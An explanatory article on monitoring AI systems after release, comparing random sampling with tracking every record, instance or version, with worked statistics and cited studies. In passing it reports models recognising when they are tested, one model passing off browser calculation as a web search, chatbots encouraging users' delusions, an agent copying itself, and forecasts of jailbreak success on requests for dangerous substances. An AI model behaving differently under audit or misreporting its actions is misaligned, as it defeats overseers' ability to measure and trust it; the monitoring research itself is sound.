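# Monitoring AI systems after release: sampling versus tracking every instance

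## What is monitored after release, and what counts as an instance

Post-deployment monitoring is the measurement of an AI system, or of its effects, after people have put it to real use. Developers monitor to find faults that their tests missed, companies that build products on AI models monitor to protect their customers, and regulators want evidence about both. A monitoring team can examine a representative sample, meaning records or people selected at random with known probabilities, so that the results hold for the whole within a margin of error. Or it can try to track everything, including every conversation, copy and version. The team will find it hard to choose between the two before it decides what "everything" includes.

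### Why testing before release falls short

Developers already test their models before release. One reason this does not settle the matter is chance. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same request can get a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how much this matters for current models. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants, and put each question to every model six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When every answer had to be right, across four runs of all four variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Over all 18 models in the study, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. A test that asks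 once will expose a constant failure, but it can easily pass over a question that the model fails one time in six. (The percentages themselves do not carry over to ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions on which at least one model had already slipped.)

Real use is also more varied than any test. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), testers have to know which harm to look for and tend to build tests around situations that have gone wrong before, and models can often tell when they are being tested. GPT-5.2 classified conventional test sets as tests almost every time, but classified real conversations as tests only 5.4% of the time. Misuse is even harder to foresee, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that most organisations do not list misuse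 scenarios systematically. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models with strong benchmark scores gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

OpenAI replays real conversations to predict how often a model will misbehave after release. It deletes the older model's reply, has the unreleased model write a new one, and counts the bad replies. Across about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, the predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, which is accurate enough to be useful. The method would also have caught the one new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI found in those releases, in which a model used its browser as a calculator and presented this as a web search. Monitoring after release is still needed, however. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than about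 one in 200,000 messages. The conversations also come from people who were talking to the older model, and they may use a more capable one differently. Finally, the replay stops after a single reply, so it does not show what the user would do next.

Some effects take time to appear. A support team that checks every draft an assistant writes may stop checking after a few months of good ones, and testing the drafts won't reveal this. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists long-term tracking among the practical obstacles to monitoring because it requires extra logging and long observation.

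### The NIST definition and its six categories

That document, published in March 2026 as AI 800-4 by the US standards institute NIST, also supplies a working definition. "Post-deployment" is the period after a system goes into at least partial working operation, and "monitoring" is any type of measurement, continuous or not. Rao and colleagues derived six categories of monitoring from 87 papers and from three workshops with more than 250 participants. Each comes with a question, to which a customer-service assistant can give some content:

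- Functionality: does the system continue to work as intended? The assistant should still quote the current refund policy.
- Operational: does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure? It should answer as promptly on the busiest day of the year as on any other.
- Human factors: is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? Customers should know that they are talking to software.
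- Security: can the system withstand attack and misuse? A stranger should not be able to talk it into revealing someone else's order.
- Compliance: does the system adhere to the relevant laws and rules? Consumer law limits what it may tell a customer about a faulty product.
- Large-scale impacts: does the system promote human flourishing? It should not serve some groups of customers worse than others.

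The last category is narrower than it sounds, because Rao and colleagues cover only the system and the components that interact with it directly. They leave out societal indicators, wider economic trends and the spread of AI models. Their scope includes how often the assistant refuses to pass a customer to a human agent, but not whether call centres employ fewer people as a result. This limit is sensible for a document about systems, but it excludes many downstream effects, meaning changes in the world that result from a system's use, as distinct from its output. A monitoring team has to use incident reports, surveys and studies of outcomes to learn about those effects.

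### Six things to count

Suppose a developer sells its customer-service assistant to 500 companies. Each company writes its own instructions for the assistant and connects it to its own order system. Customers have about 2,000 conversations a day with each company's assistant, or a million a day in all. Ten million customers hold accounts. The developer changes the model or its safeguards twice a month, and each company edits its instructions once a month. Twenty companies have also trained the model on their own past correspondence. In this example, "track every instance" could mean any of six things.

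| Unit | What it is | Number in the example | What tracking every one would involve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | The stored trace of one interaction or agent run, also called a transcript or log | 1 million a day | Keeping or checking each conversation |
| User account | One customer's login at one company | 10 million | Linking a customer's conversations over months |
| Instance | One running copy of a system in one setting, with its own instructions, tools and memory | 500 | Comparing each company's assistant with the others |
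| Version | A system as it stands between two changes to its model, instructions, safeguards or serving software | 24 a year from the developer's changes alone; about 18,000 with the companies' edits | Testing again after each change |
| Modified copy | A model made from another by further training, merging, compression or removal of safeguards | 20 | Finding each copy and testing it separately |
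| Affected person | Anyone for whom the assistant's work has consequences, with or without an account | Unknown | Following people who may appear in no record |

The choice of unit changes what a number means. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses 1,000 refunds a day, which is 0.1% of records and may look tolerable. If the refusals are spread evenly, each company has two a day. If they all come from one company with badly written instructions, half of that company's customers are getting a wrong answer, while 499 of the 500 instances are fine. Telling these cases apart requires records that name the company. The argument for sampling is about rates, so its unit must be specified too.

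"Instance" is the least settled of these terms. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines it much more narrowly, as one user plus one history of interaction, which is roughly a chat session. Asking the chatbot to regenerate an answer creates a new instance, because the two continuations can diverge. By this definition the assistant has at least a million instances a day, rather than 500. The narrow definition suits the paper's aim, which was to let someone who deals with an AI agent check that particular agent. The wider one is usually more helpful for monitoring, because a company's instructions and tools stay the same from one chat to the next, which makes evidence from one chat relevant to the others.

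It is not always clear what counts as one AI agent. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection and brings in models from other firms. By the time investigators arrive three months later, some of the agents no longer exist. Someone who copies an agent may copy only the model, or its instructions and memory as well, and an agent can persist while its owner gradually replaces every part of it. To assign legal liability, Arbel and colleagues want to group agents by shared goals, which are very hard to observe. A monitoring team needs less information, mostly just enough labels on each record to sort the records by company, version or account, depending on the question.

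What would those labels be? *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, or *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) in full citation,

 lists the agent instance, its operator, the person or process that authorised it, the tools available to it, the scope and duration of its authority, and whatever evidence an investigator would need to reconstruct its actions. Chan and colleagues add a link from each sub-agent to the agent that started it, and they would let investigators attach an incident to an instance, a user, a type of customer such as hospitals, one version or all versions. Little of this is routine yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) placed such identifiers at an early stage of development, and Rao and colleagues likewise call them neither standardised nor mature.

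### Storing, screening and reading

A company that claims to monitor all its conversations may mean that it stores them, that a machine checks them, or that a person reads them. Storage requires no readers, but reading all of the assistant's million daily records at three minutes each would take 50,000 hours, or more than 6,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Universal screening reduces the reading by running an automated check over every record and passing only the flagged ones to people. If the check flags one record in 200, about 31 people could read the resulting 5,000 conversations in one shift.

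A stored record is valuable mainly because someone can go back to it after a complaint. Until then, it is not evidence that the system works. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that deployed systems produce operational data just by running, and that it is a separate question when such data can support a judgement about the system. The log may show that the assistant closed a case in forty seconds, but not whether the customer was owed a refund.

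Screening involves only a narrow judgement, because the check looks for what its designers had in mind, and it makes mistakes. A person can notice something that nobody had thought to look for, but human review takes far more time and intrudes far more on privacy. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes developers' checks for misuse as highly automated, so that few employees need access to chat logs. A company can therefore truthfully report that it monitors everything, even if a harmful conversation in its archive passed the automated check and no person ever read it. A company can also combine the methods, for instance by storing and screening every record and having people read a random few hundred, including some that the check did not flag.

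Whether an organisation samples records or screens them all, it can work only within its sampling frame, the list of everything it could have drawn or screened. The 1.3 million conversations in OpenAI's study came only from ChatGPT users who allow the company to use their data to improve its models, so the study did not cover users who had refused. Similarly, "every record" means every record in an organisation's own frame, and these frames differ a great deal.

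### Who holds which information

Stein and colleagues sort post-deployment information into three kinds. Integration and usage information covers which products contain a model and how heavily each industry or region uses it. Application usage information covers what people do with a particular product, including the conversations themselves. Impact and incident information covers harms, near-misses and effects on society. No single party is well placed to collect all three.

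The developer knows how it trained and tested the model and when it changed it. Whether it sees any conversations depends on its other roles. OpenAI develops the model behind ChatGPT, hosts it and runs the application, so it can see many conversations. Mistral developed its Mistral Large model, but Microsoft hosts it on its cloud and sells access to application builders. A cloud host like Microsoft can measure how much each customer uses the model, and the conversations pass through its machines, but its customers expect it to respect their privacy. Stein and colleagues note that hosts may still process the data anonymously for safety purposes. Where a company runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone may download) on its own hardware, there is no outside host that could supply usage data.

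The deploying company can see its own instructions, conversations and complaints. In the example, that means 2,000 conversations a day and nothing from the other 499 companies, so it cannot tell whether a fault is its own or the developer's. In health care, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) assigns the technical side, such as drift in the model's behaviour, to the developer, and the safety of clinical work to the hospital or other organisation that adopts the product. It adds that when data is held separately, it may be impossible for anyone to follow patients through to their health outcomes. Chains of suppliers make this worse, because a customer may not know which system a product is built on. Chan and colleagues therefore want a firm that modifies and resells another's system to pass along the original system's identifier.

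Users know things that logs don't contain, such as whether the refund arrived, or whether they gave up on a valid claim because the assistant told them they had none. But each user knows only their own case, and those who donate their chat logs to researchers are not a representative sample, because people who know they are sharing may behave differently or decline to share. Employers also have an incomplete view when staff use AI through personal accounts.

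Regulators start with the least information because, unless the law obliges companies to report, they depend on what companies volunteer. Stein and colleagues warn that the companies that cooperate may not be typical. Even asking a developer for simple totals, such as how many requests it has refused or how many accounts it has closed, may give it a reason to detect less misuse. Outside researchers are in much the same position. As OpenAI acknowledges, user conversations are private and labs usually cannot share them, so the most informative evidence about how a model behaves is often available only to the company that built it.

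## The case for sampling: measuring how common an effect is

Suppose the developer of the customer-service assistant wants to know how often it wrongly refuses a refund. Reading a random 10,000 of one day's million conversations would take 500 hours instead of 50,000, and would usually give an answer close enough to act on. The argument that such a sample is enough has five premises:

1. The question is how common an effect is. A sample can show that the assistant mishandles 1% of conversations, but it cannot produce a list of the customers who are owed money.
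2. Every record had a chance of entering the sample. If one company withholds its logs, even a huge sample from the other 499 provides no evidence about that company.
3. The system stays the same while the monitors gather evidence. If the developer changes the model halfway through, the result is an average of two versions and may be true of neither.
4. The system's copies behave alike. A sample of 10,000 conversations includes only about 20 from each company. That is too few to judge any one company's assistant, so the developer has to assume that the overall rate applies to each.
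5. The record shows the effect. If the logs do not reveal whether the company owed the customer a refund, reading more of them does not help.

Screening every record depends on premises 2 and 5 as much as sampling does, because both use the same archive. If either premise fails, the remedy is to collect different records. Tracking every instance has an advantage over sampling mainly when one of the other three premises fails.

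### How precise a sample is

Score each conversation 1 if it shows the effect and 0 if it does not. If a share p of all conversations show it, the scores have a variance of p(1−p). Averaging n independent scores divides that variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the rate in a sample and the true rate:

√(p(1−p)/n)

About 95% of random samples give a rate within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. For a rate of 1% and a sample of 10,000 records, the standard error is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 10,000), or about 0.1 percentage points, so the margin of error is about ±0.2 points.

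The formula does not contain the total number of conversations, which has only a slight effect on the margin. Because monitors do not draw the same conversation twice, the standard error is multiplied by √((N−n)/(N−1)), where N is the size of the population. The margin is ±0.194 points for 10,000 records out of a million and ±0.195 for 10,000 out of a billion. Sampling 0.001% of the traffic is nearly as good as sampling 1% of it here because a random draw is evidence about the mix of conversations, and the mix can be the same at any volume.

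Sample size matters much more. For the assistant's million daily conversations and a true rate of 1%, the costs and margins are as follows:

| Conversations read | Margin of error (percentage points) | Hours of reading, at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±0.62 | 50 |
| 10,000 | ±0.19 | 500 |
| 100,000 | ±0.06 | 5,000 |
| All 1,000,000 | None from sampling | 50,000 |

Reading ten times as many records makes the margin of error only about three times narrower, until the sample approaches the whole population. The acceptable margin also depends on the rate. A margin of 0.2 percentage points is tolerable when the rate is 1% but too wide to be useful when it is 0.01%. At that lower rate, 10,000 records contain one case on average, so rare harms need a separate calculation.

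### Strata and weights

Most records in a simple random sample come from whatever is most common. Suppose 50,000 of the million daily conversations concern refunds, and the developer expects most of the serious mistakes there. The developer can divide the conversations into refund and non-refund groups, called strata, and draw 5,000 from each. Each refund conversation then has a 1 in 10 chance of selection, compared with 1 in 190 for any other conversation.

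Say the readers find mistakes in 400 of the refund conversations and 10 of the others. Adding these up gives 410 mistakes in 10,000 records, or 4.1%, which is far too high because the developer oversampled refund conversations. To correct for this, the developer weights each record by the inverse of its chance of selection. Each refund conversation in the sample stands for 10, and each of the others stands for 190, so the estimate is 400 × 10 + 10 × 190 = 5,900 mistakes in a million conversations, or 0.59%.

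Stratifying narrows the margin on this overall rate slightly, from about ±0.15 to ±0.12 percentage points. The improvement is much larger for refund conversations, which have an error rate of 8%. A simple random sample of the same size would have included only about 500 of them, for a margin of ±2.4 points, while the stratified sample reduces that to about ±0.7.

The same weighting works for any design in which conversations have different chances of selection, provided that the monitors know those chances and none is zero. Weighting cannot account for conversations that could never have entered the sample.

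### What people use chatbots for

In 2024 the public had little data on how people used AI chatbots, although the companies that ran them held millions of conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to analyse samples of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, without having staff read them. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model titles the groups and arranges them in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

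In a random sample of a million conversations from one week in October 2024, web and mobile app development was the largest category, at over 10% of conversations. Because Clio does not need a list of categories in advance, it can also reveal uses that nobody had thought to count. In one group of conversations, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and removed them. However, Clio can only group patterns that recur across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues do not consider it useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

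*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) combined a complete count with a sample. OpenAI can count messages without interpreting them, and the daily total rose from 451 million in June 2024 to 2.6 billion a year later. Deciding whether a message is related to work takes judgement, so the researchers had a language model label one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. They estimated that the share unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%. They did not need a sixfold larger sample to measure the later share equally well, even though traffic had grown almost sixfold.

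Practical guidance, writing and seeking information made up about 77% of use. Only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. An earlier analysis, based on posts in online forums and articles, had ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI. Chatterji and colleagues think its sources were unrepresentative, which is plausible, since few people post about routine uses such as correcting an email.

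Their own sample had gaps too. It left out business accounts, people who were not logged in, users who gave their age as under 18, anyone who had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages, deleted conversations, and banned accounts. The last two exclusions may make little difference to an estimate of how many people want help with writing. They would be a serious problem in a study of misuse, because the worst offenders are likely to be among the accounts OpenAI has banned.

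The results also may not carry over to other chatbots. Programming accounted for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, whereas an Anthropic study put it at 33% of work-related conversations with Claude. The two figures have different denominators, but Chatterji and colleagues attribute part of the gap to differences in who uses each product.

OpenAI now repeats this kind of measurement regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 but leaves out business accounts and the coding agent Codex, so it probably understates business and technical use. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* for an earlier edition reports a sample of 100,000 conversations a month. A simple random sample of that size would measure a share near 50% to within about 0.3 percentage points, which is more than enough to follow most monthly changes in use.

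### Counting messages or people

A random sample of conversations overrepresents heavy users. Suppose 90 customers have one conversation a week with the assistant and 10 customers have 30 each. The heavy users are 10% of the customers but have 300 of the 390 conversations, or 77%. If the assistant has some bad effect on heavy users only, and it shows in all their conversations, about 77% of the sampled conversations will show it. That rate is correct for conversations, but a manager who takes it as the share of customers affected will be badly wrong, because only 10% are.

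To estimate the share of customers affected, the company can draw customers at random and then one conversation from each, or weight each conversation by the inverse of the number its customer had. One conversation per customer may miss an occasional effect, so the company may have to look at several. Chatterji and colleagues drew two samples for a subset of about 130,000 ChatGPT users. One had 1.58 million messages and counted users in proportion to how much they wrote, and the other had at most six messages from each user.

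Length has a similar effect. For some of its analyses, the Clio team sampled Claude's replies and then looked up the conversations they came from, which favours long conversations because they contain more replies. Sampling conversations directly gives long and short ones an equal chance of being selected. OpenAI reports that some shares in Signals differ from those in the 2025 study because Signals samples messages uniformly, while the study first sampled conversations and then one message from each.

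The gap between people and messages is especially large for mental distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for both:

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

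A user counts towards the middle column even if only one of their messages shows the sign, while all their ordinary messages lower the percentage in the right column. For suicide, the figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% would be about 560,000 people. The number of people is more relevant to a health service, but a team deciding how many messages to route to a safer model needs the share of messages. OpenAI published neither a sample size nor a margin of error for these estimates. It called them initial and warned that they might change materially as its methods improved.

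### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is a more fully documented attempt to measure an uncommon harm. Researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions looked for conversations that could lead a person to hold false beliefs (reality distortion), make moral judgements that were not their own (value judgement distortion), or act in ways that did not fit their values (action distortion). In a severe case of reality distortion, the chatbot might confirm a user's delusion that the government is plotting against them. In a severe case of action distortion, a user might hand over decisions in many areas of life to the chatbot.

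The sample consisted of 1,499,397 random conversations from Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. To save money, a small model first filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical requests. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each kind of distortion in the remaining 110,233 conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four conditions that might make distortion more likely, including the user's vulnerability.

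Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the other two kinds were rarer. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. The figures depend heavily on the severity threshold. Including moderate potential raises the figure for reality distortion to about 0.5%, or at least 7,200 conversations.

The rates also varied by subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. A follow-up study could therefore find many more cases for the same effort by sampling extra conversations about relationships, then giving each of them less weight when estimating the overall rate.

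These rates all measure potential harm. To measure actual harm, the researchers looked for signs such as a user regretting that they had sent a message Claude wrote. They found actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (95% interval 0.045% to 0.052%) and actual action distortion in 0.018%. They think both rates are probably underestimates, because a user may never notice the harm or may not come back to mention it. Premise 5 therefore fails here, and a larger sample of the same conversations would not correct the problem.

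The study also shows how much the meaning of a rate depends on premises 3 and 4. About 62% of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5, 22% used Claude Haiku 4.5, 13% used Claude Opus 4.5, and the rest used older models. The 0.076% rate describes that mixture in one week of December, and the rate for any single model may have been higher or lower. Sharma and colleagues use it to estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The estimate assumes that that chatbot's models and users resemble Claude's, although the researchers expect rates to vary substantially between providers.

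The team needed older conversations to see whether the problem was growing, but Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. So the team used more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate and severe potential for distortion became more common in these conversations, with a sharp rise around June 2025. But users chose which conversations to rate, and the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed. The sample is large enough to give a narrow margin of error for rated conversations, but even a larger one couldn't establish whether the problem grew in unrated ones.

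### When the labeller makes mistakes

All of these studies relied on language models to label the records, and a labeller's mistakes do not shrink as the sample grows. Let S be the labeller's sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flags, and let F be its false alarm rate, the share of harmless records that it flags. If the true rate is p, the share of all records that it flags is

q = pS + (1−p)F

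Suppose 0.1% of conversations show an effect, and the labeller flags 90% of these and 0.5% of the rest. It will flag about 0.59% of all conversations, nearly six times the true rate. A bigger sample would measure that 0.59% more precisely but would not correct the labeller's errors.

Rearranging the formula gives p = (q−F)/(S−F), which recovers the true rate if the monitors know S and F. For a rare effect, a small error in F can cause a large error in the estimate. If the monitors believed that F was 0.4% when it was actually 0.5%, they would estimate a rate of 0.21%, about twice the true rate.

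A more direct remedy is to have people label a random part of the sample, including some records the machine did not flag. Suppose the machine labels 100,000 conversations and flags 2,000 (2%). People read 500 of the flagged conversations and confirm 300, so each confirmed case stands for four. They also read 2,000 of the 98,000 unflagged conversations and find four cases the machine missed, each of which stands for 49. The corrected total is 300 × 4 + 4 × 49 = 1,396 cases, or about 1.4%.

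The margin of error is now about ±0.2 points, compared with ±0.07 for 100,000 perfectly labelled conversations. Most of the uncertainty comes from those four missed cases, because finding two more or two fewer would change the estimated total by about 100. Once a machine can label large numbers of records, the amount of careful human reading often limits precision more than sample size does.

In the disempowerment study, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is encouraging, but it does not provide a correction for the published rates, because the accuracy figures do not describe ordinary traffic. The 50 conversations came from the thumbs-up-or-down data, and the researchers deliberately included extra severe cases.

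Fifty conversations are also too few to reveal a small false alarm rate, which could greatly inflate the estimate. A rate of 0.076% amounts to about 1,140 conversations in the sample. If Opus had wrongly rated 1% of the 110,233 filtered conversations as severe, those errors alone would have produced about 1,100 cases. The filter causes errors in the opposite direction. In a test on 5,000 conversations, it discarded about 12% of those that the full labeller rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. The 95% intervals don't account for either problem, because they allow only for chance in drawing the sample. The study's summaries describe users who ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators after Claude had encouraged their beliefs, so the effect is real, but its rate could be noticeably higher or lower than the published figure. Sharma and colleagues also advise against treating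 their results as high-precision estimates.

OpenAI compares its difficulty to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. This problem particularly affects rates per user, because every message is another chance for a false alarm. Chatterji and colleagues' totals for July 2025 imply about 26 messages per user per week. If a check wrongly flagged one message in 100,000, and the errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 0.026% of users each week, which is more than a third of OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania.

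Measured changes in a rate over time can be more reliable than the measured rates themselves. If a labeller flags a fraction S of real cases and wrongly flags a fraction F of the rest, and both fractions stay the same, the difference between two measured rates is (S−F) times the true difference. The false alarms that inflate both rates cancel out, so a sensitive labeller with few false alarms will get the change nearly right. This only works while the labeller and its definitions stay fixed, and OpenAI cautions that its future measurements may not be comparable with its past ones because its tools keep evolving.

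Human labels are imperfect too. Clinicians whom OpenAI asked to judge whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were acceptable agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A monitoring team should therefore have at least two people label some of the same records, to see how much its corrected rate depends on who did the labeling.

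## Rare harms: how likely a sample is to catch them

Premise 1 limits the argument for sampling to questions about how common an effect is, but monitors sometimes need to find an instance of it. Suppose the customer-service assistant occasionally gives a stranger another customer's home address. The developer needs to see at least one of these conversations to repair the fault, and ideally all of them to warn the affected customers, so a good estimate of how often this happens would not be enough.

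### The chance of finding a case

Let p be the share of records that show the harm. A randomly drawn record is harmless with probability 1−p, and m independent draws are all harmless with probability (1−p)^m. The chance that a sample of m records contains at least one case is therefore

1−(1−p)^m

A small random sample is likely to catch a common fault but not a rare one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing whether researchers at AI companies understand the work AI has done for them. If the researchers would fail on a quarter of their projects, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of including a failure. If they would fail on 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. For a harm that appears in one record in ten million, it requires a sample of 46 million records.

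It is often easier to think about the number of cases in an archive. If there are K cases and the monitors examine a random fraction f of the records, each case escapes with probability 1−f. All K escape with probability (1−f)^K, so the chance of finding at least one is

1−(1−f)^K

The assistant has 100 million conversations in 100 days. Suppose ten of them reveal an address. A 1% sample, which is a million records, has a probability of 1−0.99^10, or about 10%, of containing at least one of the ten. OpenAI gives a similar example for its replay method, in which a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a run of one million. For a 95% chance of catching at least one of the ten, the monitors need to sample a fraction f = 1−0.05^(1/10), or about 26%, of the archive. Even then they would find only 2.6 of the ten cases on average. A 95% chance of finding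 all ten requires sampling 99.5% of the archive.

The total number of conversations hardly affects the precision of an estimated rate, but it greatly affects the chance of catching a rare harm. If ten cases exist among a million conversations, a sample of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of including at least one. If the same ten cases are among a billion conversations, the chance is 0.01%.

The chance of catching a rare harm also depends on how monitors choose the records. Suppose they read every record from one day in a hundred, chosen at random. If all ten cases happened on the same day, the chance of finding any is 1% rather than 10%.

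Monitors are much more likely to catch a rare harm if they know which conversations to sample. Suppose all ten cases are among the 2% of conversations in which a customer asks about someone else's order. A random half of those conversations is still only a million records, but it has a 99.9% chance of including at least one case. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper on OpenAI's replay method, suggest oversampling risky conversations in this way and then correcting for the oversampling. But if all ten cases are in other conversations, this sample will contain none of them. Williams and colleagues also warn that old conversations may never trigger a failure that comes from a new model's new abilities.

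### What a clean sample rules out

If monitors read n random records and find no case of a harm, the harm may still occur at some low rate p. The highest rate reasonably compatible with this result is the p at which the chance of a clean sample, (1−p)^n, equals 5%. For small p, ln(1−p) is about −p, so pn is about −ln(0.05), which is almost exactly 3. This gives the "rule of three": if n random records contain no case, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

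| Records read, with no case found | Upper limit on the rate | Cases this would allow in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 30 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or zero. But a company that has read 10,000 conversations without finding the harm cannot promise its customers that it never happens.

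Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that ChatGPT traffic would contain no new kind of misaligned behaviour at a rate of 0.003% or more. Their audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found none. This is good evidence against a widespread new fault, but a behaviour just below that threshold could still occur almost 30,000 times in a billion replies. The audit may also have missed new misbehaviour, since the main evidence that it can recognise any is one fairly common case, in which a model used a browser as a calculator while passing it off as a search tool.

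The limit also applies only to the conditions that produced the records. Williams and colleagues used replayed conversations to predict that GPT-5.4 would do the calculator trick in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000, or 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the replay setup and the live service, which more replays would not have removed.

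### Checks that miss cases

The formulas so far assume that the monitors recognise every case in the records they check. If their check has a sensitivity of s, they detect a case in a given record with probability s·p, so s·p replaces p. The chance of detecting at least one case becomes 1−(1−s·p)^m, and the upper limit after a clean result becomes 3/(s·n). If the check misses half of all cases, the monitors need twice as many records.

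*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) used this reasoning to plan a search for flawed tasks in tests of AI agents, such as tasks where the agent can look up the answer in its files. If reviewers find no flaws, they need to have checked 59 transcripts to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% contain one, assuming they never miss a flaw. They need about 75 if they catch 80% of flaws, and about 120 if they catch half. (For a limit of 2.5%, the formula gives 119 transcripts with a perfect check and 239 with one that catches half. The paper prints 99 and 199, which are correct for 3%.) All of these figures assume that people confirm each flag, so that false alarms are not counted as flaws.

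Mohl and colleagues meant 50% sensitivity to be a cautious assumption for AI checkers, but it was too optimistic for some checkers. Measured sensitivity ranged from 93% for one checker looking for guessable answers to 17% for another looking for broken tools. At 17%, it would take a clean result from about 350 transcripts to support the same conclusion. The 17% figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 46%, because the reviewers had confirmed only ten cases of that flaw.

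Mohl and colleagues recommend about 100 confirmed cases for a usable estimate of sensitivity. That requires reading about 1,000 transcripts if 10% contain the flaw, but a million if the harm appears in one record in 10,000. Monitors can plant artificial cases instead, but these may be too easy to detect. When Mohl and colleagues gave agents the correct answers and told them to reveal that they had them, the checkers caught nearly every case. Agents that had the answers but weren't told to reveal it rarely made it so obvious.

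All of these formulas fail if a system's conduct is not independent of the audit.

### Forecasting from the extremes of a sample

A sample with no cases in it can still contain near misses. A model that refuses a dangerous request today might comply if someone sends the identical request a thousand times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore measure the probability that each request produces the harmful behaviour, rather than whether it did so once. If n requests have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful reply is

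1−(1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−pₙ)

This is the earlier formula with a different p for each request. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 86%, although no single request looks dangerous.

Much of the risk often comes from the few requests most likely to produce a harmful output, and a larger set of requests will usually include worse ones. To estimate how much worse, Jones and colleagues take the ten highest probabilities of a harmful output (p) in a test, convert each to −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line against the logarithm of the number of requests. On this line, −ln p for the worst request shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

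For example, suppose the worst 1 in 100 requests each have a probability p of at least 0.01% of producing a harmful output, and the worst 1 in 1,000 have at least 0.1%. This tenfold step reduces −ln p by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If the next two tenfold steps each reduce it by another quarter, it falls to 3.9, a probability of about 2%. A developer who has seen nothing worse than 0.1% in a test of 1,000 requests should therefore expect 100,000 requests to include one that produces a harmful output about one time in 50.

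The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. That is coarse, but it can separate a risk of one in a million from one in a hundred. The method's forecasts of the worst request were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests.

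The forecasts assume that future requests resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when requests differ, and they extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. A language model wrote the requests in the misuse experiments, whereas a real attacker can study the refusals and change tactics.

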